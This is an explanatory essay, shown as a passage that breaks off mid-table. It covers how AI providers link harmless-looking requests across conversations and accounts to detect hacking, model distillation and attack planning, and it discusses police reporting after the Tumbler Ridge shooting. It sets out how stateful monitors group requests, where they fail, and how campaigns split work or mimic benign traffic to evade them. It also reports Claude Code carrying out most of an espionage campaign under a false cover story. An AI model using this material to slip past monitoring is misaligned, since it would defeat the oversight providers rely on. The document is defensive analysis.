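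The companies have gone further where their own business was at risk. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing detection methods and information about violations of their terms to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. This copying, called distillation, means training a new model on an existing model's answers. It is also a form of distributed intent, since a copier needs a great many answers, most of which would look harmless alone. So competitors can cooperate against a pattern of ordinary requests when they want to, but someone planning an attack might send only a dozen requests, far fewer than a copier.

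Since 2023, social media companies have used a programme called Lantern to share information, such as email addresses, about accounts that broke their rules against child sexual exploitation. The people using those accounts have usually done something clearly forbidden. If AI companies shared the names of people whose questions were each allowed, nearly everyone on the list would be innocent.

Competition law would also complicate such a list. Rivals may generally work together on safety, but they may not use that cooperation to fix prices or keep someone out of the market. A joint list of banned users could cut off a person or a small company from all the leading models at once, and the excluded customer might call that a boycott. A 2015 US law shields companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about threats to computer systems, but it probably doesn't cover information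 about users' chemistry questions. Companies would face less legal risk if they shared evidence and each made its own decision than if they agreed to ban people together. That would also be fairer to anyone whom one company had misjudged.

Privacy law also limits what companies can share. In Europe, a company needs a legal basis for passing on personal data, may share no more than the purpose requires, and faces special restrictions on data about criminal offences. TMNL's experience suggests that a good purpose isn't enough if the data concern mostly innocent people. In the United States, a 1986 law restricts when communication services may disclose the contents of customers' messages, but how far it applies to chatbots is unsettled. A 2001 law protects American banks from lawsuits when they tell each other about customers they suspect of laundering money, but AI companies have no equally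 clear permission to discuss a user's questions with each other.

An AI company that wanted to match its users with a competitor's would also need to know which accounts belonged to the same people. Pharmacies check an identity document at each sale of pseudoephedrine, but the Tennessee group still got past the register with false ones. Most chatbot users have shown no document, and many could open an account with each company under a different email address. The Forum's members could also compare only their own users, so the combined record would miss any questions a user took to a company outside the Forum.

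## Linking AI queries across conversations and accounts

An AI provider rarely knows what a user asks its competitors, but it can compare all the requests that reach its own models. Anthropic has described doing this after a hacking campaign and after several attempts to copy its models. In each case, the individual requests looked ordinary, and investigators understood the operation only after connecting many of them.

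### How Anthropic connected the requests

Anthropic detected the hacking campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude they were testing defences for a security company.

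The activity was eventually detected because it went on for so long. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and informed the authorities and some of the targets. They concluded from the number, speed and pattern of the requests that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the hands-on work by itself. At the peak, it carried out several operations a second, faster than a person could type instructions.

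Speed like that is good evidence that a program is sending the requests, but weaker evidence of hacking, because many honest programmers also let agents run all night. Some break-ins had succeeded by the time Anthropic mapped the campaign. In response, the company improved its classifiers for hacking and started work on earlier detection and on better ways to investigate operations spread over many sessions.

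Model copying involves far more requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. One typical prompt, which anyone might write, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data. Anthropic saw hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

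Much of the evidence Anthropic cites for linking the accounts came from outside the questions, including IP addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic also compared the timing of one campaign with MiniMax's public product plans.

Anthropic does not say in either report how many innocent accounts its investigators suspected. Error rates are available only from experiments, which so far rely on simulated attacks.

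### From one conversation to one account

Isak and Dressman gave nine models the same two harmful projects in different ways to measure what is lost when a model sees each conversation alone. The share of attempts that obtained at least half of what the project needed was 18.7% when a single message contained the whole project and 37.4% when the requests came in separate conversations. Splitting the requests made no meaningful difference for at least two of the models.

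The obvious remedy is to keep a history for each account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a benchmark for such defences in 2025. They started with 4,800 computer-written questions on dangerous biology and kept only those that well-guarded models refused, weak models got wrong, and several strong models answered the same way. Fifty biology questions remained, along with some on computer security. The benchmark tests whether a detector can recognise a user who asks for the answers in harmless-looking pieces. The innocent users in the test ask about the same fields, so the detector cannot succeed just by identifying the subject.

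The defence stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model read them together. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gets 0.5. Adding the history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one, which was trained specially for the task. A history therefore seems to help most when the model reading it is good at combining evidence. Both models still produced many more false positives when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

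Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist instead of a list of suspicious requests. Experts write down the components that each kind of attack needs. After every conversation, the detector ticks off any component that the user has obtained:

H_new = H_old ∪ S

flag if |H_new ∩ R| / |R| ≥ θ

Here H is the set of components the user has obtained so far, S the set from the latest conversation, R the set that a particular attack requires, and θ the threshold. If an attack needs eight components and θ is 75%, obtaining six of them triggers a flag.

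A checklist avoids the main problem with counting a user's questions, because a student who asks the same thing 50 times gets only one tick. It also gives a reviewer specific evidence to examine, such as six named components out of eight. But the detector never removes a tick. A chemistry teacher who uses a chatbot for ten years could fill more of the list than a plotter would in a hurried month, so a provider would probably need to let old ticks expire. The checklist also covers only what its designers thought of.

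Both defences assume that one account means one person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that a reseller used to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that added up that account's requests would have treated the customers' separate projects as one. A distributed attack depends on the opposite mistake, which is treating one person's accounts as belonging to several people.

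### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

A provider could look for related accounts by comparing every new request with every earlier one, but that would take too long while the user waits. In *Stateful Online Monitoring*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe a monitor that saves time by sorting requests into groups as they arrive:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
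2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It puts the request into the groups whose typical embedding is closest, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests and discards duplicates.
4. If the new request has a high score, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, a second language model reads the suspicious requests together. It then allows or refuses the new one.

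If five accounts each send a request with a score of 0.4, an ordinary monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would let all five through. If the system groups those requests together, their scores add up to 2, which may be enough to send them to the second model. Its instructions are to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition in one, and to allow defensive or educational work that does not form a coherent attack. The system uses this model so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

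The researchers tested the monitor by having AI agents work on hacking exercises divided among separate accounts, then mixing the resulting conversations with innocent ones. The standard monitor in the table is the same language model judging one conversation at a time.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Hacking campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
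| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor reached 85.0% recall with less than half the standard monitor's false positives, and it caught campaigns about 30% earlier. But its false positive rate of 4.30% would still mean 43,000 flags per million innocent conversations, and in the test each flag was a refusal rather than a note to a reviewer. Anthropic's newer classifier refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Although the units differ somewhat, the gap suggests that few providers would accept a monitor that interrupts one innocent conversation in 23.

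The monitor's advantage also narrows as innocent traffic grows. With ten innocent conversations per harmful one, it caught more than 80% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 2% to 3%. With 100 per harmful one, it reached that detection rate only at a false-positive rate of 4.30%. A likely reason is that more innocent traffic includes more requests that happen to resemble parts of an attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the method works best if the provider first filters the traffic so that harmful conversations are not too rare.

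Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They found that related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The final design therefore compares each request with several groups and passes only the strongest evidence to the second model. An unexpected benefit was that the monitor detected similarities between attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, since people who do this tend to reuse variations of the same text under new accounts. A determined attacker could still complete part of a task undetected.

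The test treated all the hacking exercises as harmful, although the researchers do not argue that a provider should refuse them. The exercises come from competitions and training, and students solve them to learn. If a hundred students entered the same competition, their requests would form the kind of group this monitor is designed to detect.

### Innocent people who behave alike

The competition would be a case of benign coordination, which limits how well any monitor of this kind can work. Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, studied this problem for model copying in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Khilar asked what a provider could learn from each account's questions alone, without useful payment or network data.

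The study used a public log of real ChatGPT conversations, treating each scrambled internet address as an account. Khilar added simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 requests a week, with each account sending no more than a typical user. The monitor summarises the subjects each account asks about and looks for accounts whose subjects differ from the previous month's traffic in the same way. It then tests whether the most coherent group of accounts is more unusual than the most unusual groups of past weeks.

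Khilar designed the monitor on one set of weeks, fixed every setting, and then ran it once on 17 later weeks. Its three main detectors caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of the later weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In the earlier weeks, monitors that checked each account separately had caught almost none of these campaigns. When one of Khilar's detectors raised an alarm in those earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

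The 2% is the share of campaign-free weekly samples in which the monitor raised an alarm. It cannot be compared with the 4.30% for innocent conversations, because it counts samples, not conversations. Each sample contained at most a few hundred accounts, and a provider with millions would have far more innocent groups that the monitor could mistake for a campaign.

Campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these samples. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would have a share of 0.05%. In the larger populations, the campaign's accounts still scored above the threshold if someone specified which accounts to score, but the detector could no longer find them itself because it picked out innocent groups first.

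Some of those innocent groups are a provider's customers. For example, a company choosing an AI model may run a standard set of test questions through it from several accounts. Khilar simulated such a customer sending school mathematics problems from ten accounts, and the detectors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of the unseen weeks, about as often as they did for copying. The monitor detects a group of accounts with an unusual shared interest, whatever the reason.

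The amount of benign coordination also changes over time. By one of Khilar's measures, it roughly doubled between two periods of the same log. In an early version of the monitor, thresholds meant to cause false alarms in 1% of weeks caused them in 12% of later weeks. Khilar therefore recommends setting thresholds from whole past weeks of real traffic. Artificial weeks made by shuffling users or questions break up the classes and companies that the monitor has to tolerate. A provider should also keep an older set of reference weeks, in case the recent ones contain an undetected campaign that the monitor would then treat as normal.

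Testing on traffic that is too tidy can make a detector look better than it is. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared batches of 1,500 questions with past innocent questions. They reported a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and the detector caught every batch that came entirely from someone copying the model and 59.0% of batches in which the copier sent 5% of the questions. But they drew their innocent batches at random from fixed collections of questions. When Khilar applied the same statistical test to whole weeks of chat traffic, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms, it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks.

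### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Khilar also gives a simple proof of how much benign coordination can weaken a monitor. Suppose in some weeks an innocent group asks questions that are statistically identical to a campaign's. Let π be the probability that such a group appears in a given week, and α the probability that the monitor raises an alarm in a week without a campaign. The monitor's power, or recall for campaigns, is the probability that it raises an alarm in a week with a campaign.

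Since the monitor can't distinguish the innocent group from the campaign, it must react to both equally often. The innocent group alone therefore causes an alarm in a share π × power of the weeks without a campaign. That share cannot exceed α, so

power ≤ α/π.

If α is 1% and π is 20%, power is at most 5%. Suppose there are 1,000 weeks without a campaign. About 200 of them contain a class of students whose questions about the same homework match the campaign's. The monitor may raise only ten alarms in the 1,000 weeks. Even if all ten fall in the homework weeks, it flags one class in 20, so it also catches one campaign in 20. To catch half the campaigns, a provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 10% of weeks without a campaign.

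A more intelligent monitor would not help, because the limit comes from the questions and not from whoever reads them. But it applies only when the two groups match exactly. If they differ even slightly, the provider can accumulate evidence over time. Under simplifying assumptions, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio that one week of campaign traffic provides. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, which corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of about 1.65 a week, detection takes around nine weeks. If the campaign resembles innocent users more closely and D falls to 0.25, it takes around 18. A copier who needs months of answers may still be at work by then.

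In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector improved the copied model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. This figure comes from one small model and one mathematics test, so it may not hold for a serious competitor.

Some real copying may use requests that almost exactly match those of ordinary users. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. Real people wrote these requests for their own purposes, and each account sent about six a day on average. Khilar did not simulate this case, but points out that a monitor that sees only the questions cannot pick out such traffic if it looks just like that of other users. Alibaba's campaign, by contrast, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, and its software inserted the same instruction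 into every request, which Khilar says allowed Anthropic to link the accounts.

### Why payment and network data help

The proof also explains why Anthropic's investigators relied so heavily on evidence other than the questions themselves. A class may ask the same things as a group of copiers, but its members normally pay with different cards. Suppose the members share payment details in only one such class in 100. An innocent group that matches the campaign in both questions and payment details then appears in 0.2% of weeks, compared with 20% for questions alone. With α at 1%, α/π is 5. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound no longer limits the monitor.

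Links also make the search easier. Finding 50 unknown accounts among 10,000 means searching an enormous number of possible groups, and some innocent group will always look odd. If the provider already knows 15 of the 50 from a shared payment method, it only has to look for other accounts that resemble those 15. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. The conditions were favourable, with ideal thresholds and a known number of accounts to find.

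But innocent people also share payment and network data. A university may pay for a whole class, a family may use one card, and thousands of customers of a privacy service may appear to share an address. A proxy service that sells access to Claude can link a copier to people who only wanted a chatbot in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer one. Anthropic found one such service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

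Even a correct link does not make every linked account dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic investigated a small team, probably freelancers based in Russia, who were using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. It linked nine accounts to the group, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A monitor that flagged every account linked to a suspicious one would have identified the team correctly but misclassified the content of those eight accounts.

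Providers can also gather evidence by experiment. Khilar suggests slowing down a suspected group at random times and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also implicated innocent teams that had set up backup accounts in 82% to 98% of cases. The test took about twelve weeks and worsened service for everyone in the group.

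### From hacking and copying to weapons

The experiments most closely related to weapons follow a single account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used biology questions that well-guarded models refuse, and one of Isak and Dressman's two projects was a physical weapon. The studies that compare accounts are about hacking and copying, and several features that make those activities detectable may be absent when someone is planning an attack.

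One is the volume of requests. The hackers of 2025 sent thousands at their peak, but someone planning an attack with a weapon might need only a few answers and finish within a week. A monitor that needs nine weeks of evidence would be useless against them. Copiers also have to give something up to hide, while someone who needs so few answers gives up little.

Another way to link queries is by similarity. The requests in a hacking campaign tend to involve the same computers and tools, so their embeddings are close together. Prompts from someone copying a model are also similar, because they concentrate on the abilities the copier wants. But a person preparing an attack might ask about a chemical, renting a van and a station's opening hours. A monitor that groups requests by meaning would put these with requests from chemistry students, families moving house and tourists, respectively. A checklist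 could connect the three, but only if they came from one account or if other data showed that the accounts belonged together.

Intent is also harder to confirm than a break-in, because a break-in's victims may find traces of it. Anthropic describes a Russia-based user who was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. It calls detection difficult because the user's requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches "seem individually mundane". But the intent was also visible without linking these requests, because the user had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

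Anthropic's biology cases are harder to judge. The company describes five research projects that could have supported biological weapons, but does not assert that the scientists meant harm. In two of them, its classifier allowed most of the work, as intended, because the same research could lead to medicines. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot determine intent in such work, and that a provider also needs information about the account and the institution, and stored records of past use.

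Knowing which institutions are involved narrows the search but isn't enough to show which projects are dangerous. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had looked only where it already saw reason for concern.

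## Deciding what to do about a flag

A reviewer who opens a flagged account may find a harmful plan, a draft of a novel, or something they can't classify. An AI company can respond in at least six ways, listed roughly from mildest to most serious.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Harm if the user is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account more closely | A weak flag | Some loss of privacy, usually without the user's knowledge |
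| Ask about the purpose | A doubt that an answer could settle | Delay and embarrassment |
| Limit the service, for instance to a weaker model | A risky subject and an unclear purpose | Worse help, perhaps for months |
| Refuse a request | A request too dangerous to answer for this user | The user has to look elsewhere |
| Close the account | A broken rule or strong signs of a harmful project | Lost work, perhaps lost income |
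| Tell an authority | Signs that the user may hurt someone | A police visit, an arrest or a lasting record |

Let p be the chance that a flagged user is dangerous, B the harm that a response would prevent if so, and H the harm it would do to an innocent user. The response does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

In the earlier worked example, about one in 620 accounts still flagged after the second check belonged to a plotter. To be justified, a response to these accounts must prevent about 620 times as much harm in the real case as it causes in each mistaken one. Having someone read the account easily meets this standard. Sending the police to 620 homes might meet it too, if that reliably stopped a massacre. But B includes only the harm the response actually prevents, so it shrinks if the police get too many reports to investigate any properly.

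Closing an account and calling the police require different evidence. A company can ban someone for breaking its rules, whatever they intended, but it should report them to the police only if it believes they may cause harm. When harmful intent is spread over many innocent-looking requests, the user may not have broken any rule. It is then better to start by reading the user's history and asking about their project than by banning them. A ban would also stop the company from seeing what the user does next.

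### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over content about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company closed it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students aged 11 to 13 and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the B.C. government (2026).

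OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not report it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), a vice president of the company, explained that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before it would contact the police. The company also has a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not discover her second account until after her name became public.

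The letter says that OpenAI would report the first account if it found it today. The company had made its criteria more flexible "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting, to allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts closed under the old criteria. Such a review might have found this one in time, but she also credits later lessons for the change in how OpenAI would handle it, so the first revision may not have been enough. A company that lowers its threshold already has a list of people who fell just short of the old one, and rereading those cases takes much less work than searching for new ones.

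This was a single account with overt signs, and OpenAI's system detected it. The case is therefore useful for deciding when to call the police, but it provides little evidence about how to connect innocent-looking requests. Even detecting the second account was a simpler problem, because it meant recognising a banned customer.

### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI in a federal court in California in April, and another thirty suits followed on 2 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the province of British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. By November the company faced 41 suits.

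The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders declined. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision, according to a Korean lawyer's column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (Jeong, 2026).

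The plaintiffs also say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to accept and reinforce a user's violent thoughts when it should have restrained them. The province adds that the company negligently supplied the chatbot again to someone it had banned for violent misuse. The province wants money for policing, health care and a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

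The claim about not warning the police relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 ruling by California's Supreme Court. A patient had told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. One of the bereaved husbands argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including the shooter.

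In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. This free-speech argument fits the claims about ChatGPT's answers better than the claim about OpenAI not telling the police.

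No court has ruled on these claims. Nobody has proved how specific the June 2025 conversations were, who decided against a report, or whether a report would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but an apology does not establish legal liability. Jeong points out that the account's falling below OpenAI's own threshold does not settle what the law required.

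On 3 December the judge ordered that most of the chat logs be made public on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may show how alarming the messages were, but they cannot show what police would have done if they had received a report eight months before the attack. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist did tell the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go.

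### Two hundred referrals and no outcomes

OpenAI now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). In October it also announced milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

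OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries were involved, or how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters.

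Without outcomes, a count of referrals doesn't measure accuracy. Perhaps 150 of the 200 people reported were dangerous, or only two. The count also leaves out any dangerous people OpenAI didn't report. If referrals rise to 400 in the next quarter, the cause could be more plots, a lower threshold for reporting, or more users.

Outcomes would help, but they have to be interpreted carefully. If police visit a man, find nothing and leave, they may have frightened him out of an attack or bothered someone who was joking. An arrest doesn't prove that the referral was right either. One of the two cases OpenAI cited in support of its claim concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an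 order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators had to judge from half the conversation whether he was planning, fantasising or following the chatbot's lead.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful information would be how many referrals the police closed as unfounded and what a second reviewer concluded about a sample of accounts just below the threshold.

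Less is public about Anthropic's practice. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises news reports of two cases. In August a user told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and called the San Francisco police. He said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him. Six weeks later a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and then said she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and Anthropic reported her. Prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

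Both users had made open threats, so Anthropic had good reason to report them even if their explanations were true. But it has published no threshold or deadline for reporting. In the San Francisco case, the user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and the police heard about it on Tuesday morning. A European shop that suspects a buyer of explosives precursors has 24 hours to report it.

### What reporting laws settle for other businesses

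American law sets the standard for when a bank must report a suspicious customer, the deadline and the recipient, so banks don't have to design their own reporting systems. It also provides the legal protection and secrecy described earlier. Sellers of explosives precursors in Europe and drug wholesalers in the United States also have a legal standard for reporting and a named recipient.

AI companies already use a system like this for child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report such material when they learn of it, and largely protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and sends them to the police.

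| | US banks | US online services reporting child sexual abuse | AI companies reporting planned violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The government | The government | Each company |
| Protection from lawsuits | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Uncertain |
| Whether the customer may know | No | Not forbidden | Each company decides |
| Who receives the report | FinCEN | NCMEC | No single body |

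OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. One user can generate several reports to NCMEC, and software can recognise a known illegal image far more reliably than anyone can recognise a sincere threat, so the difference between this figure and the number of reports about violence doesn't show that the company reports too little violence.

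Legal protection is uncertain partly because it is unclear which laws cover chatbots. The 1986 law on disclosing customers' messages allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, and gives companies a defence if they rely on it in good faith. But the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that this law applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, AI companies are freer to share conversations with the police but cannot count on that defence when they do. Jeong describes a similar dilemma in South Korea, where a company risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports.

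A bank can report a customer without alerting them by leaving the account open. When an AI company bans a user, the user learns that the company noticed something, and a dangerous user can then hide evidence or open another account. If police are going to investigate, it may be better for the company to ask them before closing the account, provided the chatbot refuses anything dangerous in the meantime.

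Without a named recipient for reports, a company with users around the world loses time finding the right police force for each case. After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada direct points of contact with Canadian police, but that helps only one company in one country. A national office that took reports from every AI company could also notice when two of them report the same person, which neither company could see alone.

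### Should reporting be compulsory?

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that if a chatbot user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available. Companies would also have to publish safety plans with figures on how they handle harmful content. The bill as introduced would not require them to report a dangerous user to the police.

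A House of Commons committee began hearings on the bill in November, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts amendments. British Columbia's attorney general has separately proposed changes to Canada's criminal code. In the United States, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on a duty that judges developed for therapists rather than a statute written for AI companies. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of advanced AI to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it mainly covers dangerous model failures rather than what a user may be planning.

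Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, says that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). A company has commercial reasons to hesitate, since customers may leave a service that reports people to the police. The police may also know things the company can't, such as whether the user owns guns or has threatened someone before. A message that leaves a company's reviewer unsure could convince police who also have a complaint from a neighbour.

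Earlier warning is less useful if nobody has time to act on it. At its current rate OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, which the world's police forces can manage. If a company with 500 million users had to report one user in 10,000 each year, it would send 50,000 reports. Fines for missed cases would push the number up, as they did for banks. Researchers at Stanford University found in 2024 that NCMEC's reports were already overwhelming police, who struggled to tell which were most urgent. Norway's security service failed to follow up in time even on a customs list of dozens of names that included Breivik's.

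The other objection is that people with violent thoughts will stop talking about them. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that even the current bill's unclear duties and large fines would lead companies to monitor users more and disclose more conversations to the police. OpenAI accepted part of the concern in 2025, when it said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police (CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*).

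In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted rules like the one in Tarasoff, and found that a mandatory duty for therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This was possibly because some patients avoided treatment or hid their thoughts, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study of an outcome with many causes, and a chatbot may help a violent person less than a therapist does. Still, it is a reason not to assume that compulsory reporting saves lives.

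A badly designed duty could also discourage companies from looking. Jeong calls it a paradox that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. A law that punished companies only for ignoring what they noticed would worsen this problem, unless it also required some monitoring.

The case for a narrow duty to report is fairly good. The duty would apply when a trained person has read the conversation and believes the user may kill or seriously injure someone. The law would name who receives the report and protect companies that make honest mistakes, whether in reporting or in not reporting. If the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, this duty would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. It should not extend to patterns of innocent-looking requests, because nearly everyone a detector flags for such a pattern is innocent.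 A company that finds such a pattern should investigate, and report only if it finds evidence about the person's intentions.

### When the flag is wrong

The best-documented mistakes come from older online services. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, and he lost his phone number and years of emails and photographs, *The New York Times* reported in 2022.

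People who teach computer security have had similar trouble, because their lessons resemble the attacks they warn against. In 2019 YouTube penalised the channel Cyber Weapons Lab for its hacking videos and blocked it from uploading new ones. After the presenter complained publicly, YouTube said it had made a mistake and restored the videos. A researcher without an audience might have waited much longer for a correction.

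Mistakes of this kind at AI companies are harder to document, because outsiders cannot see the conversation or the reason for the ban. OpenAI says users can appeal and that it reviews the appeals. Even if it published the number of successful appeals, that number would understate its mistakes, because some innocent people never appeal and a reviewer at the same company may repeat the first reviewer's error. Appeals should therefore go to someone who did not make the original decision and who can reverse it.

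An innocent user also needs to know what to explain. A novelist who is told only that she broke the company's rules cannot know that a chapter about a bombing raised the flag, but telling users which messages raised it helps a plotter avoid the same mistake next time. Naming the subject and the general kind of concern is a reasonable compromise when one conversation led to the ban. It works less well when the company has linked several accounts, because the explanation might reveal something about another user, and the banned user may know nothing about the linked accounts.

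Suppose a company bans a user and reports them to the police, then learns on appeal that the alarming messages were part of a play. The company can restore the account the same day, but it can't undo a police visit, and the police still have the report and may have shared it with other agencies. The company should send the police a correction, and the police should attach it to the file so that the next officer who looks up the name sees both.

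## Limiting the cost to privacy

A provider that judges each request alone can delete it almost immediately, but one that links requests has to keep the innocent ones too, because nobody can tell in advance which harmless-looking request will matter later. It also has to work out which requests came from the same person, often from payment or network data, and this can attach a name to questions that someone meant to ask anonymously. Once the requests are linked, staff can search them for other purposes as easily as for signs of a plot.

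Joining the records also reveals private facts that no single record does. A question about nausea, a payment to a clinic and a question about trains to another state mean little separately, but together they suggest that someone is pregnant and may be seeking an abortion. A method that is good at inferring a plot from scattered requests will also be good at inferring private facts like these.

### What each record discloses

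| Record | What one entry shows | What a long history can reveal |
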